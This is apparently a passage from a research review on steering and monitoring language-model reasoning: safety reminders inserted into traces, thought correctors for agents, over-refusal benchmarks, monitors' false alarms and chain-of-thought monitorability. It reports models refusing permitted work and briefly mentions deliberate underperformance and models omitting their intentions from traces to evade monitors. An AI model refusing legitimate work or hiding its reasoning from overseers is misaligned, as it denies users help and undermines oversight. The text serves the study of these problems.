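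STAR-PólyaMath took 87 minutes on an average Apex problem and more than eight hours on the longest. Its accuracy might be partly due to the number of attempts it makes, since GPT-5.5 was scored on single attempts in the comparison. A majority vote among several GPT-5.5 attempts might not match that accuracy. On the problem with the false bound, GPT-5.5 was wrong in seven of eight attempts, so a vote would probably fail if most of those attempts gave the same wrong answer. But nobody has tested GPT-5.5 on the whole set with 24 attempts and a good method of choosing among them.

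The baseline for Cognitive Demand Steering is also weak. When Scoville and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly at medium reasoning effort, it solved only 5% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. It solved 70% with their system. In the tests of STAR-PólyaMath, the same model scored 97.5% at its highest effort setting, though on AIME 2025 alone. A user with access to that setting might gain more by switching to it than by adding a controller.

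Because the reasoner writes less and finishes sooner, MetaCtrl's savings don't depend on such a comparison, and its modest gains in accuracy can't come from extra reasoning. The saved computation could be used to attempt each problem a second time or to check the answer, but Wen and colleagues did not test whether this would raise accuracy further.

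## Can monitors steer reasoning away from unsafe conduct?

In tests on open-weight models, short safety reminders inserted into the reasoning trace greatly reduced harmful answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. At least one such method also made a model refuse more harmless requests. A second model can also rewrite an agent's plan for each action before the agent acts. This reduced unsafe actions, and in one large test it also helped agents complete legitimate work they would otherwise have refused.

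### Redirecting instead of blocking

A blocking monitor checks each action and ends the run if the action looks unsafe. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, contrast this with correcting the thought that leads to the action:

blocking: final action = STOP if the monitor judges the action unsafe, otherwise the original action

redirecting: t′ = R(t, o, h), then new action ~ M(t′)

Here t is the agent's current thought, o is what the agent observes, h is the task history, and R is the corrector. The agent M then chooses its action based on the corrected thought t′.

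Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent plans to delete a folder without looking inside. A monitor that blocks the deletion also ends the task, even if the folder holds only temporary files. A corrector can change the plan so that the agent lists the contents first. The agent then deletes the folder if the files are disposable, and otherwise can leave them alone or ask the user.

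If a monitor redirects the model instead of blocking it, a false alarm adds one extra check but doesn't end the task, provided that the model can recognise afterwards that the request was harmless. If the model refuses after every redirection, redirecting is no better than blocking. A useful test therefore has to include both harmless and harmful requests.

The case for redirecting is weaker when a user asks a single harmful question, because there may be no legitimate task to continue and the model should refuse. A reminder can still help the model be selective, so that it reconsiders a harmful question but answers a harmless one.

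### Choosing the moment for a reminder

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Guard*, time the reminder by the model's attention. They observed that models often recognise a harmful request while restating it, but then work on it anyway. Their method, ReasoningGuard, therefore looks for the point where the restatement ends. Within a window of at most 25 tokens from the start of the trace, it computes

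attention received by token j = average weight that later tokens in the window give to token j

The average covers all the attention calculations in the network's last layer. The reminder goes directly after the token that receives the most attention.

Because the window is so short, the reminder always comes early. Wang and colleagues tried two fixed positions with R1-Llama-8B to test whether the exact position mattered. The table shows results for the final answers. AdvBench, like SORRY-Bench, is a set of harmful requests. The XSTest score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model refuses that benchmark's harmful requests and answers its harmless ones.

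| Position of the reminder | Harmful answers, AdvBench (%) | Requests fulfilled, SORRY-Bench (%) | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the trace | 4 | 24 | 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 4 | 45 | 0.84 |
| Chosen by attention | 2 | 16 | 0.81 |

Placing the reminder at the start led to a poor XSTest score, while placing it after the first sentence meant the model complied with more harmful requests. Using attention to choose the position gave the best compromise. The comparison did not include a random position within the same 25 tokens, which matters because random insertion has sometimes matched or beaten targeted edits.

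*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SafeRemind, which uses entropy instead. The team first labelled segments of reasoning traces as harmful, safe, neutral or questioning. Questioning segments contain questions such as whether the request breaks a safety policy. They were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones. The average entropy just before them was 1.30, compared with 1.45 to 1.55 before the other kinds.

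Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a direction and needs a prompt to reconsider. At each line break in the trace, SafeRemind computes the entropy of the next token and inserts a reminder if the entropy is below 0.5. A 90% probability for one token and 10% for another gives about 0.47 bits, which is low enough to trigger a reminder, while an even choice between two tokens gives 1 bit, which is too high. By default, each trace receives at most one reminder.

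Kim and colleagues acknowledge that low entropy is not evidence of danger. Entropy can be just as low for the next line of a correct calculation, so the method relies on the reasoner to ignore reminders that don't apply.

Both of these methods use the reasoning model's own signals, so neither needs a separate model. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second model to judge the text. Its method, SafeThink, scores the trace after each new step using Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. If the score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is below 0, the system discards the step, inserts a reminder and samples new candidates for that step.

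Ghosal and colleagues also varied how many of the first steps of the trace could receive reminders, testing three models, each on a different set of harmful requests. Harmful responses fell steeply when the system could intervene in the first one to three steps, and allowing later interventions added little. The result fits earlier evidence that early edits work better, but it comes from single requests whose harmful purpose is present from the start. An agent may come across the decisive fact only after several actions.

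| Method | What triggers the reminder | Separate model | Access to the reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningGuard | The most attended token near the start | No | Attention weights |
| SafeRemind | Low entropy at a line break | No | Token probabilities |
| SafeThink | A low safety score for a step | Yes | Text only |

All three also insert text into an unfinished trace, so outside developers generally can't use them with closed models.

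### What the reminder contains

ReasoningGuard's phrase consists of the word "Wait", a statement that the model should be a responsible AI, and a question about whether it should be answering. The model then generates ten short continuations, and the system keeps the one that pays the most attention to the phrase. Wang and colleagues found that continuations with a high attention score were almost always harmless, while those with a low score could be either harmless or harmful. Selecting by attention therefore rarely keeps a harmful continuation, though it may discard some harmless ones.

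SafeRemind picks a phrase at random from a fixed set. Kim and colleagues also had the reasoner write its own reminder for each request, but these reminders were much less effective. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 classified 68% of responses as safe with the reasoner's own reminders, compared with 90% with the fixed ones. The reasoner's reminders were often ambiguous, which the team attributes to the influence of the harmful request.

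This need not conflict with the advantage that Macar and colleagues found for on-policy sentences, because they had discarded any without the intended meaning.

SafeThink always inserts the same phrase, "Wait, think safely". To find it, Ghosal and colleagues asked GPT-4 for short corrections to unsafe traces, then compared how often each correction led to a safe next step and how little it changed the reasoner's probabilities. Phrases that mentioned safety worked, but "Wait, think again" did not, so interrupting the reasoning was evidently not enough on its own.

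Sampling the step again without a reminder also failed. Even the best of 20 attempts stayed below the safety threshold, while two attempts could be enough with the reminder in place. If each attempt has a probability p of being safe, then

P(at least one safe attempt in k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 18%. If a reminder raises the chance per attempt to 70%, two attempts give a 91% chance of at least one success. The reminder makes resampling practical by changing which steps the model is likely to write.

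### Results on harmful and harmless requests

The table gives some of the main results before and after each intervention. The rows are not directly comparable, because the teams used different requests, judges and definitions of harm. The SafeThink figures are averages over several models that reason about images as well as text. Its mathematics problems come from MathVista, a set of questions about images.

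| Method and reasoner | Harmful responses (%) | Mathematics (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningGuard, R1-Qwen-7B | 46.4 → 4.6 | 92.9 → 84.5 | 53.0 → 53.0 |
| ReasoningGuard, R1-Llama-8B | 41.8 → 5.7 | 85.5 → 86.4 | 52.0 → 44.0 |
| SafeRemind, R1-Qwen-7B | 55.0 → 9.5 | 88.4 → 86.2 | 39.9 → 37.4 |
| SafeThink, average | 44.0 → 5.3 | 63.5 → 63.5 | not tested |

ReasoningGuard's harm figures are averages over six tests, four of which used prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The models gave fewer harmful answers with ReasoningGuard than with the fixed opening sentence from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*. When Wang and colleagues reimplemented that method, the two models gave harmful answers 10.1% and 15.7% of the time. ReasoningGuard added only 5% to 9% to the time per token.

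On three other models (Phi-4-reasoning, QwQ-32B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3), ReasoningGuard was less effective. Their answers to SORRY-Bench fulfilled 36.4% of the harmful requests without a defence, 23.5% with ReasoningGuard, and 24.2% with a plain reminder in the prompt. ReasoningGuard had a clearer advantage in the reasoning traces, where the rate was 6.8%, compared with 15.1% for the reminder.

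Kim and colleagues report that SafeRemind produced gains of up to 45.5 percentage points across five models and six benchmarks. The largest gain, shown in the table, comes from one model on one benchmark. Four of the benchmarks measure safety, and the other two, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, measure reasoning. On the safety benchmarks, the two smaller models, which the team tested most fully, gained between 21.5 and 45.5 points. The team compared the larger models only on JailbreakBench, one of the safety benchmarks.

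SafeRemind's main drawback was over-refusal. R1-Qwen-7B refused 4.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest without the reminder and 19.2% with it. Kim and colleagues note that the model tended to avoid sensitive but legitimate questions, such as what kind of drug crack is. They then compared other ways of placing the same kind of reminder.

| Placement | Safe responses, JailbreakBench (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
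|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0 | 4.4 | 88.4 |
| In the prompt | 86.0 | 29.2 | 63.2 |
| Fixed place in the reasoning | 100.0 | 31.6 | 79.6 |
| In the answer | 99.0 | 23.6 | 74.4 |
| Chosen by entropy | 90.0 | 19.2 | 86.2 |

The entropy trigger preserved ordinary reasoning much better than reminders at fixed positions did, but it allowed more unsafe responses than a fixed reminder in the reasoning or the answer. With up to four reminders per trace, safe responses rose to 97%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, to 24.4%. An operator can choose how to balance these effects, but none of the tested settings removed the trade-off.

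SafeThink's results look better. It caused no measurable loss on MathVista and raised the average response time from 7.6 to 7.9 seconds. But a safety model should rarely need to intervene on mathematics questions, so this benchmark doesn't show what happens when a harmless question mentions weapons or drugs, which is where SafeRemind caused problems.

### Rewriting an agent's thoughts

A computer-use agent looks at a screenshot, writes a short thought about what to do next, and then clicks or types. MirrorGuard inserts a second model, with 7 billion parameters, between the thought and the action. This model reads the screenshot, the history and the thought, and writes a corrected thought. The agent then generates its action from the corrected thought.

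Training such a corrector requires many examples of dangerous plans, which are risky to collect on real computers. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated a computer in text. A language model predicted the effect of each action, while a structured record tracked files and windows so that, for instance, a deleted file stayed deleted. Another language model identified insecure thoughts and wrote corrections. The team also included secure thoughts, which made up 39% of the 24,383 training examples, so that the corrector would not learn to refuse everything.

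The table shows results for UI-TARS, a computer-use agent from ByteDance. OS-Harm and RiOSWorld test for unsafe behaviour, and the last column shows results on 39 harmless tasks. GuardAgent writes a short program to check each proposed action and ends the run if the check fails. Thought-Aligner is an earlier corrector for agents that use text-based tools.

| Defence | Unsafe, OS-Harm (%) | Unsafe, RiOSWorld (%) | Harmless tasks refused (%) |
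|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.5 | not reported |
| Larger model with instructions to correct thoughts | 10.9 | 48.4 | 2.6 |
| Thought-Aligner | 33.6 | 50.6 | 84.6 |
| GuardAgent | 16.4 | 53.9 | 20.5 |
| MirrorGuard | 1.8 | 13.0 | 5.1 |

Across six agents, the average refusal rate was 5.1% with MirrorGuard and 22.2% with GuardAgent. With only 39 tasks, 5.1% is two refusals, so small differences mean little, but the gap here is about seven tasks per agent.

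These refusal rates are also the only evidence that the agents could continue with harmless tasks, and an agent could avoid refusing but still take a detour that makes it fail. Zhang and colleagues did not compare how many tasks the agents finished, because the agents complete so few that differences would be mostly noise. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, succeeds on only about 4.4% of such tasks even without a defence.

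Correction often ends in blocking. MirrorGuard stopped an agent that was asked to add a false medical claim to an image. When the task was to upload code to GitHub, MirrorGuard corrected the plan so that the agent inspected the files first, then blocked the upload after the agent found sensitive data. Unlike ordinary blocking, this correction could have let the upload go ahead if the files had been harmless. In a closer analysis, however, both agents still acted unsafely in 41.2% of GitHub runs with MirrorGuard.

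The corrector also needs to see the agent's screenshots. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a text-only model that received descriptions of the screenshots, all the GitHub runs were unsafe, even though both correctors had learned from the same simulated examples.

### Legitimate work that sounds dangerous

An agent that refuses everything scores perfectly on a test that contains only harmful tasks. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that exposes such indiscriminate refusal. It contains 1,000 families of four tasks each. The tasks in a family use the same tools and general workflow but differ in whether the action is permitted and whether it sounds dangerous.

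One family concerns a $50,000 invoice.

- In the plainly harmless task, the agent adds a mock invoice to a budget log in an isolated test environment.
- The risky-sounding version asks for much the same thing but uses words such as "inject" and "fabricated".
- The covertly malicious version sounds like routine preparation for an audit, but it has the agent alter a real record and upload it to the company's financial system.
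- The openly harmful version asks for a falsified invoice to mislead auditors.

The two key measures are the share of risky-sounding but permitted tasks that the agent completes, and the share of covertly malicious tasks that it handles safely. GPT-5.5 handled 99.5% of the covertly malicious tasks safely but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones. Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to completing permitted tasks, since Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of them, while a version with its safety restrictions removed completed 90.2%. However, that version handled only 66.4% of the covertly malicious tasks safely, compared with 97.4% for the original.

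Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter "thought aligner" to improve both measures. Its input is the task, the names of the tools, the earlier thoughts and observations, and the agent's latest thought. They trained it with examples to leave good thoughts unchanged, redirect unsafe ones, and turn mistaken refusals back towards the authorised work. The agent then generates its next action from the thought the aligner returns. Because the aligner edits a short visible thought between requests, it can work with closed models.

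Yang and colleagues tested the aligner in ten configurations, nine with single models and one with an agent program running GPT-5.5. Completion of the permitted tasks rose in all ten, by an average of 18.2 percentage points. Safety on covertly malicious tasks rose in seven, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two, for an average gain of 5.4 points.

In one family of requests, DeepSeek V4 Flash refused to publish a bulletin praising a student because the request used words such as "penetrate" and "exploits". It then followed a politely worded request that led it to publicly target the student with cultural stereotypes. With the aligner, it published the positive bulletin and refused the other request after checking the context.

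The two key measures omit a possible drawback of the aligner. With the aligner, GPT-5.5's safety over all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, but its safety on covertly malicious tasks did not change, so the loss must come from the other three kinds. If it all came from the openly harmful tasks, safety on those would have fallen by about 16 points.

### Correcting thoughts or checking tool calls

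Yang and colleagues compared their aligner with GuardAgent on four models. They also tested the released version of Thought-Aligner and an untrained aligner with the same interface but no special training. Each cell shows the percentage of permitted tasks completed, followed by the safety percentage on covertly malicious tasks.

| Model | No defence | GuardAgent | Thought-Aligner | Untrained aligner | Trained aligner |
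|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 18.2 / 99.9 | 32.6 / 99.7 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 57.8 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 36.4 / 98.9 | 51.6 / 95.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 58.9 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 26.0 / 94.6 | 45.3 / 90.7 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 55.6 / 97.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5 / 83.5 | 26.8 / 91.9 | 37.3 / 88.7 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

GuardAgent made all four models safer, and it made GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash safer than the trained aligner did. But it can act only on tool calls that the agent proposes, so it cannot help when the agent has already refused a legitimate task. In that case, correcting the agent's thought can restart the work.

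The untrained aligner accounts for almost 20 of the 22 points gained in completed work on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and for 18 of the 29 gained on GPT-5.5. Having another model rewrite the thoughts was apparently enough to overcome many refusals. On GPT-5.5, however, the untrained aligner also reduced safety by about 12 points. Training the aligner reversed this loss and raised completion further.

The trained aligner had an advantage in this comparison. Yang and colleagues kept its training families separate from the test families, but both sets follow the same four-way design, which Thought-Aligner had not been trained on. Correctors can transfer badly to unfamiliar work. In the MirrorGuard tests, Thought-Aligner led six agents to refuse 62% of harmless tasks on average, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on structured tool calls instead of screens. An aligner trained on AgentBoundary's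 families might have similar trouble elsewhere.

A milder version of the same concern applies to SafeThink. Ghosal and colleagues chose its phrase using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks they later tested it on. The samples were separate from the test questions, but the phrase may still suit those benchmarks better than others.

### Can automatic judges measure safety?

Most of these results depend on language models as judges, whose ratings can differ considerably. Llama Guard 3 rated 53% of R1-Qwen-7B's undefended responses to JailbreakBench as safe, while Llama Guard 4 rated 73% of the same responses as safe. With SafeRemind, the figures were 90% and 92%, a gain of 37 points according to Llama Guard 3 but only 19 according to Llama Guard 4.

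Such judges also count a refusal as safe, whatever the question, so a safety score can't distinguish careful help from unnecessary refusal. On the harmless XSTest questions, Llama Guard 4 rated every response generated with SafeRemind as safe, although a keyword search found refusals in 19.2% of them.

People can also disagree about whether a single action is safe. In one RiOSWorld task, MirrorGuard let an agent run a command that only displays a folder's permissions. Zhang and colleagues consider the command harmless, but the benchmark penalised the agent for showing too little caution.

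Yang and colleagues compared their automatic judge's scores with human scores. The judge scores each run from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for safety, and a score of 2 or more passes. Its score was within one point of the human score in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for safety. But by this measure, a human score of 1 and a judge score of 2 count as agreement, even though only the judge's score is a pass.

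Annotators also found helpfulness harder to judge than safety. When several of them scored the same runs, their safety scores were identical 91.5% of the time, but their helpfulness scores only 49.6% of the time. The aligner's gains in completed work are therefore less certain than its effects on safety, although random scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain gains in all ten configurations.

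## When does steering from outside fail?

Steering from outside can fail for three main reasons: the model's answer may not depend on the text the monitor edits, the monitor may misjudge the reasoning, or the outside party may be unable to read or change the reasoning trace. A more accurate monitor solves only the second problem.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the text

Researchers mainly use two kinds of test. In a truncation test, they cut the trace after a step and make the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer as it does after the full trace, it didn't need the later steps. In an alteration test, they change a step, for example by inserting an error, and check whether the answer changes.

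Altering a reasoning step and getting a different answer shows that the text matters. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the altered step, which would make the text irrelevant to the answer, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou et al., 2025) combined an alteration test with measurements inside the model. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B requests for music playlists, some of them harmful or hateful, and inserted flawed reasoning halfway through each trace. They classed a case as "hard" if the inserted errors substantially worsened the model's performance, and as "easy" otherwise. At every step, they measured how closely the model's activations matched a pattern that distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. The inserted text affected this measure only briefly in easy cases, but for several steps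 in hard ones.

This result follows partly from how the team sorted the cases, because it classed a case as hard when the inserted text changed the outcome. The experiment also covered only one small model and artificial requests. Still, it suggests that the same model can depend on its reasoning trace for one request and not for another.

### Answers that form before the text states them

Performative reasoning is text that still looks like deliberation after the model has settled on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for it in nine open-weight models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. After each reasoning step, they applied the model's output calculation to its internal state to get a probability for the correct answer. They counted a probability above 0.3 as commitment, then checked whether the correct answer had already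 appeared in the text.

agreement = (steps where both signals are present or both are absent) ÷ (all steps)

Suppose a trace has ten steps. The internal probability passes 0.3 at step 3, and the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The signals disagree from step 3 to step 7, so agreement is 50%.

Agreement averaged 61.9% over seven reasoning benchmarks, but it depended heavily on the task. It was 91.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on PrOntoQA, a test of symbolic logic, and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which requires planning a path through a network of facts.

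The team also sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0% of about 168,000 detected mismatches, the internal probability had barely changed since the previous step, which they interpret as text written after the model had committed to an answer. This criterion would also count a step where the correct answer is in the text but its internal probability stays low. About 85% of these mismatches came from traces that did not meet the paper's own criterion for early commitment, a lead of at least two steps.

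Stronger evidence comes from tests that change the trace. Li and colleagues cut 2,088 traces at one of these apparently idle steps, made the model answer, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when the cut was one or two steps away. The table shows the difference, which is positive when cutting at the apparently idle step gave higher accuracy.

| Benchmark | Traces | Difference (percentage points) |
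|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 |
| BBH Logical Deduction | 400 | +8.0 |
| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects | 325 | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 400 | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 161 | −0.6 |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 400 | −4.5 |

The difference was close to zero on the competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and the negative result on PrOntoQA was not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the idle steps, because the team chose the idle step in each trace with the highest internal probability for the correct answer.

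In a second test, they kept the trace at full length but replaced an idle step with text from another problem's trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a different step. The difference was statistically significant, but even the larger loss is small, so few single steps seem to determine the answer. PrOntoQA was again an exception, where replacing an idle step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

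Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, that models often switch to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning trace ends. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that, mainly on easier tasks, the answer can be read from a model's internals before a monitor can infer it from the text. On harder questions, the two methods improved at more similar rates.

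Written reasoning is still useful. In the five models that Li and colleagues also tested without it, mean accuracy was 27.0% without reasoning and 68.6% with it. The difference was greatest on ProsQA, where accuracy rose from near zero to more than 94%, even though the internal signal often appeared at the very start. If the model had already determined the answer by then, it should have been able to answer without reasoning. A high early probability may therefore be a tentative preference that the later text helps to confirm.

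### Correcting text the model no longer needs

In one problem, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters had to find which of five students had the greatest average speed. The correct answer, Evelyn, had an internal probability of 0.97 after the first step. The model then calculated the speeds over ten more steps, all correct. If it had miscalculated one speed and a monitor had fixed the figure, the trace would have improved, but the model would probably have answered Evelyn with or without the correction.

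The monitor would record the edit as a successful correction. This is harmless if the answer is right. But if the model has already settled on a wrong answer, the edit could improve the derivation without changing the answer. This mismatch also occurred in the forum comparison of edits.

A monitor could test whether a correction changes the model's answer by having one copy of the model answer immediately from the original trace and another from the corrected trace. If the answers are the same, the correction has had no immediate effect, and the monitor could try something stronger, such as deleting the text back to an earlier step. Deleting text would not help if the model had settled on its answer from the question alone, because the question would still be there.

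Commitment can also be reversed. Li and colleagues added a sentence beginning with "Wait" to a model's finished reasoning, asked it to verify each step, and let it continue. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on 40 logical deduction problems, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on PrOntoQA. Four models gained an average of between 0.7 and 20.0 points across the benchmarks. Some of the largest gains started from implausibly low scores, including 0% for Llama on GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions, where guessing should score about 25%. The extra text may have fixed unfinished or badly formatted answers as well as wrong ones.

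### Changing activations instead of text

If the trace leaves out what determined the answer, a monitor has nothing to correct. One possible remedy is a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A common way to build one is to average the activations over examples that show the wanted behaviour, do the same for examples that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. During generation, the software then computes

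new activations = old activations + α × (vector ÷ length of the vector)

at one layer of the network for every token, where α sets the strength.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors make models disclose hints that influence them. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with an added cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion or a tip described as unethically obtained. The table shows the results without and with steering, in per cent. The last column covers only cases where the model chose the suggested option.

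| Model and questions | Chose the suggested option | Mentioned the cue | Did not mention the cue when choosing its option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA | 63 → 64 | 52 → 51 | 39 → 40 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA | 41 → 41 | 47 → 48 | 46 → 41 |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA | 71 → 70 | 47 → 54 | 48 → 42 |
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU | 32 → 35 | 62 → 89 | 31 → 5 |

Steering reliably increased disclosure of cues only in the largest model. With the professor cue, that model's rate of disclosure rose by 26 points on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, and by 10 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. But three models are too few to establish that size made the difference. Where steering worked, the way the team built the vector did not matter much. A vector built without naming a specific cue had about the same effect, and vectors built for one cue or dataset often worked on another.

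Steering also changed some traces in the wrong direction, which the net figures don't show. With the professor cue on GPQA, steering made Gemma-3 12B start mentioning the cue in 22% of the traces and stop mentioning it in 16%, for a net gain of 6 points. Steering also increased the share of repetitive or incoherent traces by 2 to 3 points on average, and accuracy fell by up to 7 points. A single language model assigned all the labels, and Nguyen and colleagues did not compare them with human judgements.

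Steering changed what the model disclosed but had little effect on how often it chose the suggested option. These disclosures may give a monitor something to act on, but the monitor would still have to correct the answer. A mention of the cue doesn't prove that the cue caused the answer.

### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor that checks the reasoning many times has many chances to make a mistake. Let f be the chance of a false alarm at each check and n the number of independent checks in a run with nothing to correct:

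P(at least one needless intervention) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate and its checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 500 checks, it is more than 99%. To keep the chance below 5% over 50 checks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

In practice, checks are rarely independent, because each one covers much of the same text. A monitor that wrongly flags a phrase may flag it again at every later check. False alarms then occur in fewer runs, but each of those runs may have several. The average is the same whether or not the checks are independent. With 50 checks per run and a 1% false-alarm rate per check, it is half a false alarm per run.

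When errors are rare, about half of a monitor's interventions may be needless, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reasoning steps contain an error, and a monitor flags 90% of those steps and 1% of the sound ones. It flags 90 steps correctly and 99 by mistake, so more than half of its interventions are needless.

Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce false alarms if their mistakes were independent. The false-alarm rate per check would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of a needless intervention over 50 checks would fall from 39% to 0.5%. But the pair would detect only 81% of the errors, and two language models with similar training are likely to share some mistakes.

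How much harm a false alarm does depends on the intervention, so a monitor too unreliable to use for replacing text may still be accurate enough to trigger a second look.

### Monitors that flag too much

Rule-based verifiers sometimes misread the trace, but language models acting as monitors can make far more false alarms. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, gave six open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and ethics, with one of eight kinds of cue pointing to a wrong answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite then read each model's reasoning and response and flagged apparent misbehaviour. The paper's two measures are

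missed cases = (1 − share of outputs flagged) × (share of answers changed to the suggested one)

over-sensitivity = (share of outputs flagged) × (share of answers that stayed the same)

Average missed cases ranged from 1.2% to 3.6% across the six models, and average over-sensitivity from 30.6% to 58.7%. Each figure is the product of two overall rates, not an error rate per check, so it doesn't show whether the monitor flagged the right outputs.

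For example, suppose a monitor flags 90% of outputs at random, the cue changes 20% of the answers, and 60% stay the same. The monitor would miss 2% of cases (0.1 × 0.2) and be over-sensitive in 54% (0.9 × 0.6). The actual figures for Qwen3-14B were 2.3% and 54.7%, so the low rate of missed cases is not evidence that the monitor could tell good reasoning from bad.

Yang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the monitor focusing too much on details, such as whether the reasoning mentioned the cue at all. A model can therefore look suspicious for considering a suggested answer, even if it rejects it. The monitor also made the opposite mistake in one case, where a model openly relied on misleading metadata and the monitor accepted this as reasonable use of the information provided.

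The team tried to improve monitoring by requiring a structured report with a category, supporting evidence and a confidence level. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor on pairs of better and worse reports. They scored the monitors by the harmonic mean of (1 − missed cases) and (1 − over-sensitivity). The trained monitor scored highest on six of the eight kinds of cue.

This score can reward a monitor for doing nothing. If cues change 20% of the answers, a monitor that never flags anything has 20% missed cases and no over-sensitivity, which gives

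2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ (0.8 + 1) = 89%

If cues change two thirds of the answers, the same monitor scores only 50%. Cues that offered unauthorised information were especially influential, and on these the trained monitor did worse than the untrained one. On GPQA, it scored 52.7%, down from 81.5% before training. This may be because training partly taught it to flag less often.

Better calibration would not prevent every monitoring failure, even when the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families at three levels of dependence on their reasoning and found failures at all three.

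### No access to the trace

An outside party can steer only through the access it has. In October 2025, closed models' interfaces lacked the readable reasoning traces that Kwon and colleagues needed for ReasonIF. Wu and colleagues' interruption tests require traces that the experimenter can both read and edit. In September 2026, *Capable yet Parsimonious* still said that closed providers typically offered only final answers, summaries or coarse controls over reasoning.

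The different levels of access allow different kinds of steering.

| Access | What an outside monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | Check the answer, reject it and ask again |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | Also look for problems that the summary preserves |
| Full trace as the model writes it | Also detect errors early and stop the run |
| Full trace, with the ability to continue from edited text | Also insert, replace or resample reasoning |
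| The model's activations | Also apply steering vectors and test for early commitment |

A coarse control, such as a setting for reasoning effort, may change how much the model reasons but can't correct a particular step. Without the reasoning trace, an external monitor can't distinguish a correct answer that came from sound reasoning from one that came from a mistake that happened to lead to it.

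An outside party that runs an open-weight model has every kind of access in the table, but only to that model. The provider of a closed model can run a monitor on the full trace, but customers would then have to rely on the provider's account of how often the monitor intervenes and how often it is wrong.

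## Does steerable reasoning make models harder to monitor?

Steerable reasoning can make a model harder to monitor if the model itself gains control over its reasoning. In one experiment, training that gave a model more control over its reasoning trace also made the trace less informative to a monitor. But an outside system can edit a trace even if the model has little control over it. Existing models that better follow instructions about their reasoning are not consistently harder to monitor.

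### The argument for low steerability

The argument that poor control over the trace protects oversight has three premises:

1. A model's trace can reveal intentions that its actions don't.
2. A model with enough control over its trace could leave those intentions out.
3. Current models have little such control.

If all three hold, a monitor can put some trust in what it reads, and better control would weaken that trust.

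Good evidence supports the claim that traces reveal more than actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the traces of models such as GPT-5 Thinking can be far more effective than watching only their actions and outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test. Its actions look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability, so only the reasoning could show the difference. The trace matters less for highly destructive actions, which are usually incriminating enough on their own.

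A model could leave its intentions out of the trace only on some tasks, because it has to write out part of its reasoning to solve hard enough problems. Even when a model can omit its intentions, it won't necessarily do so.

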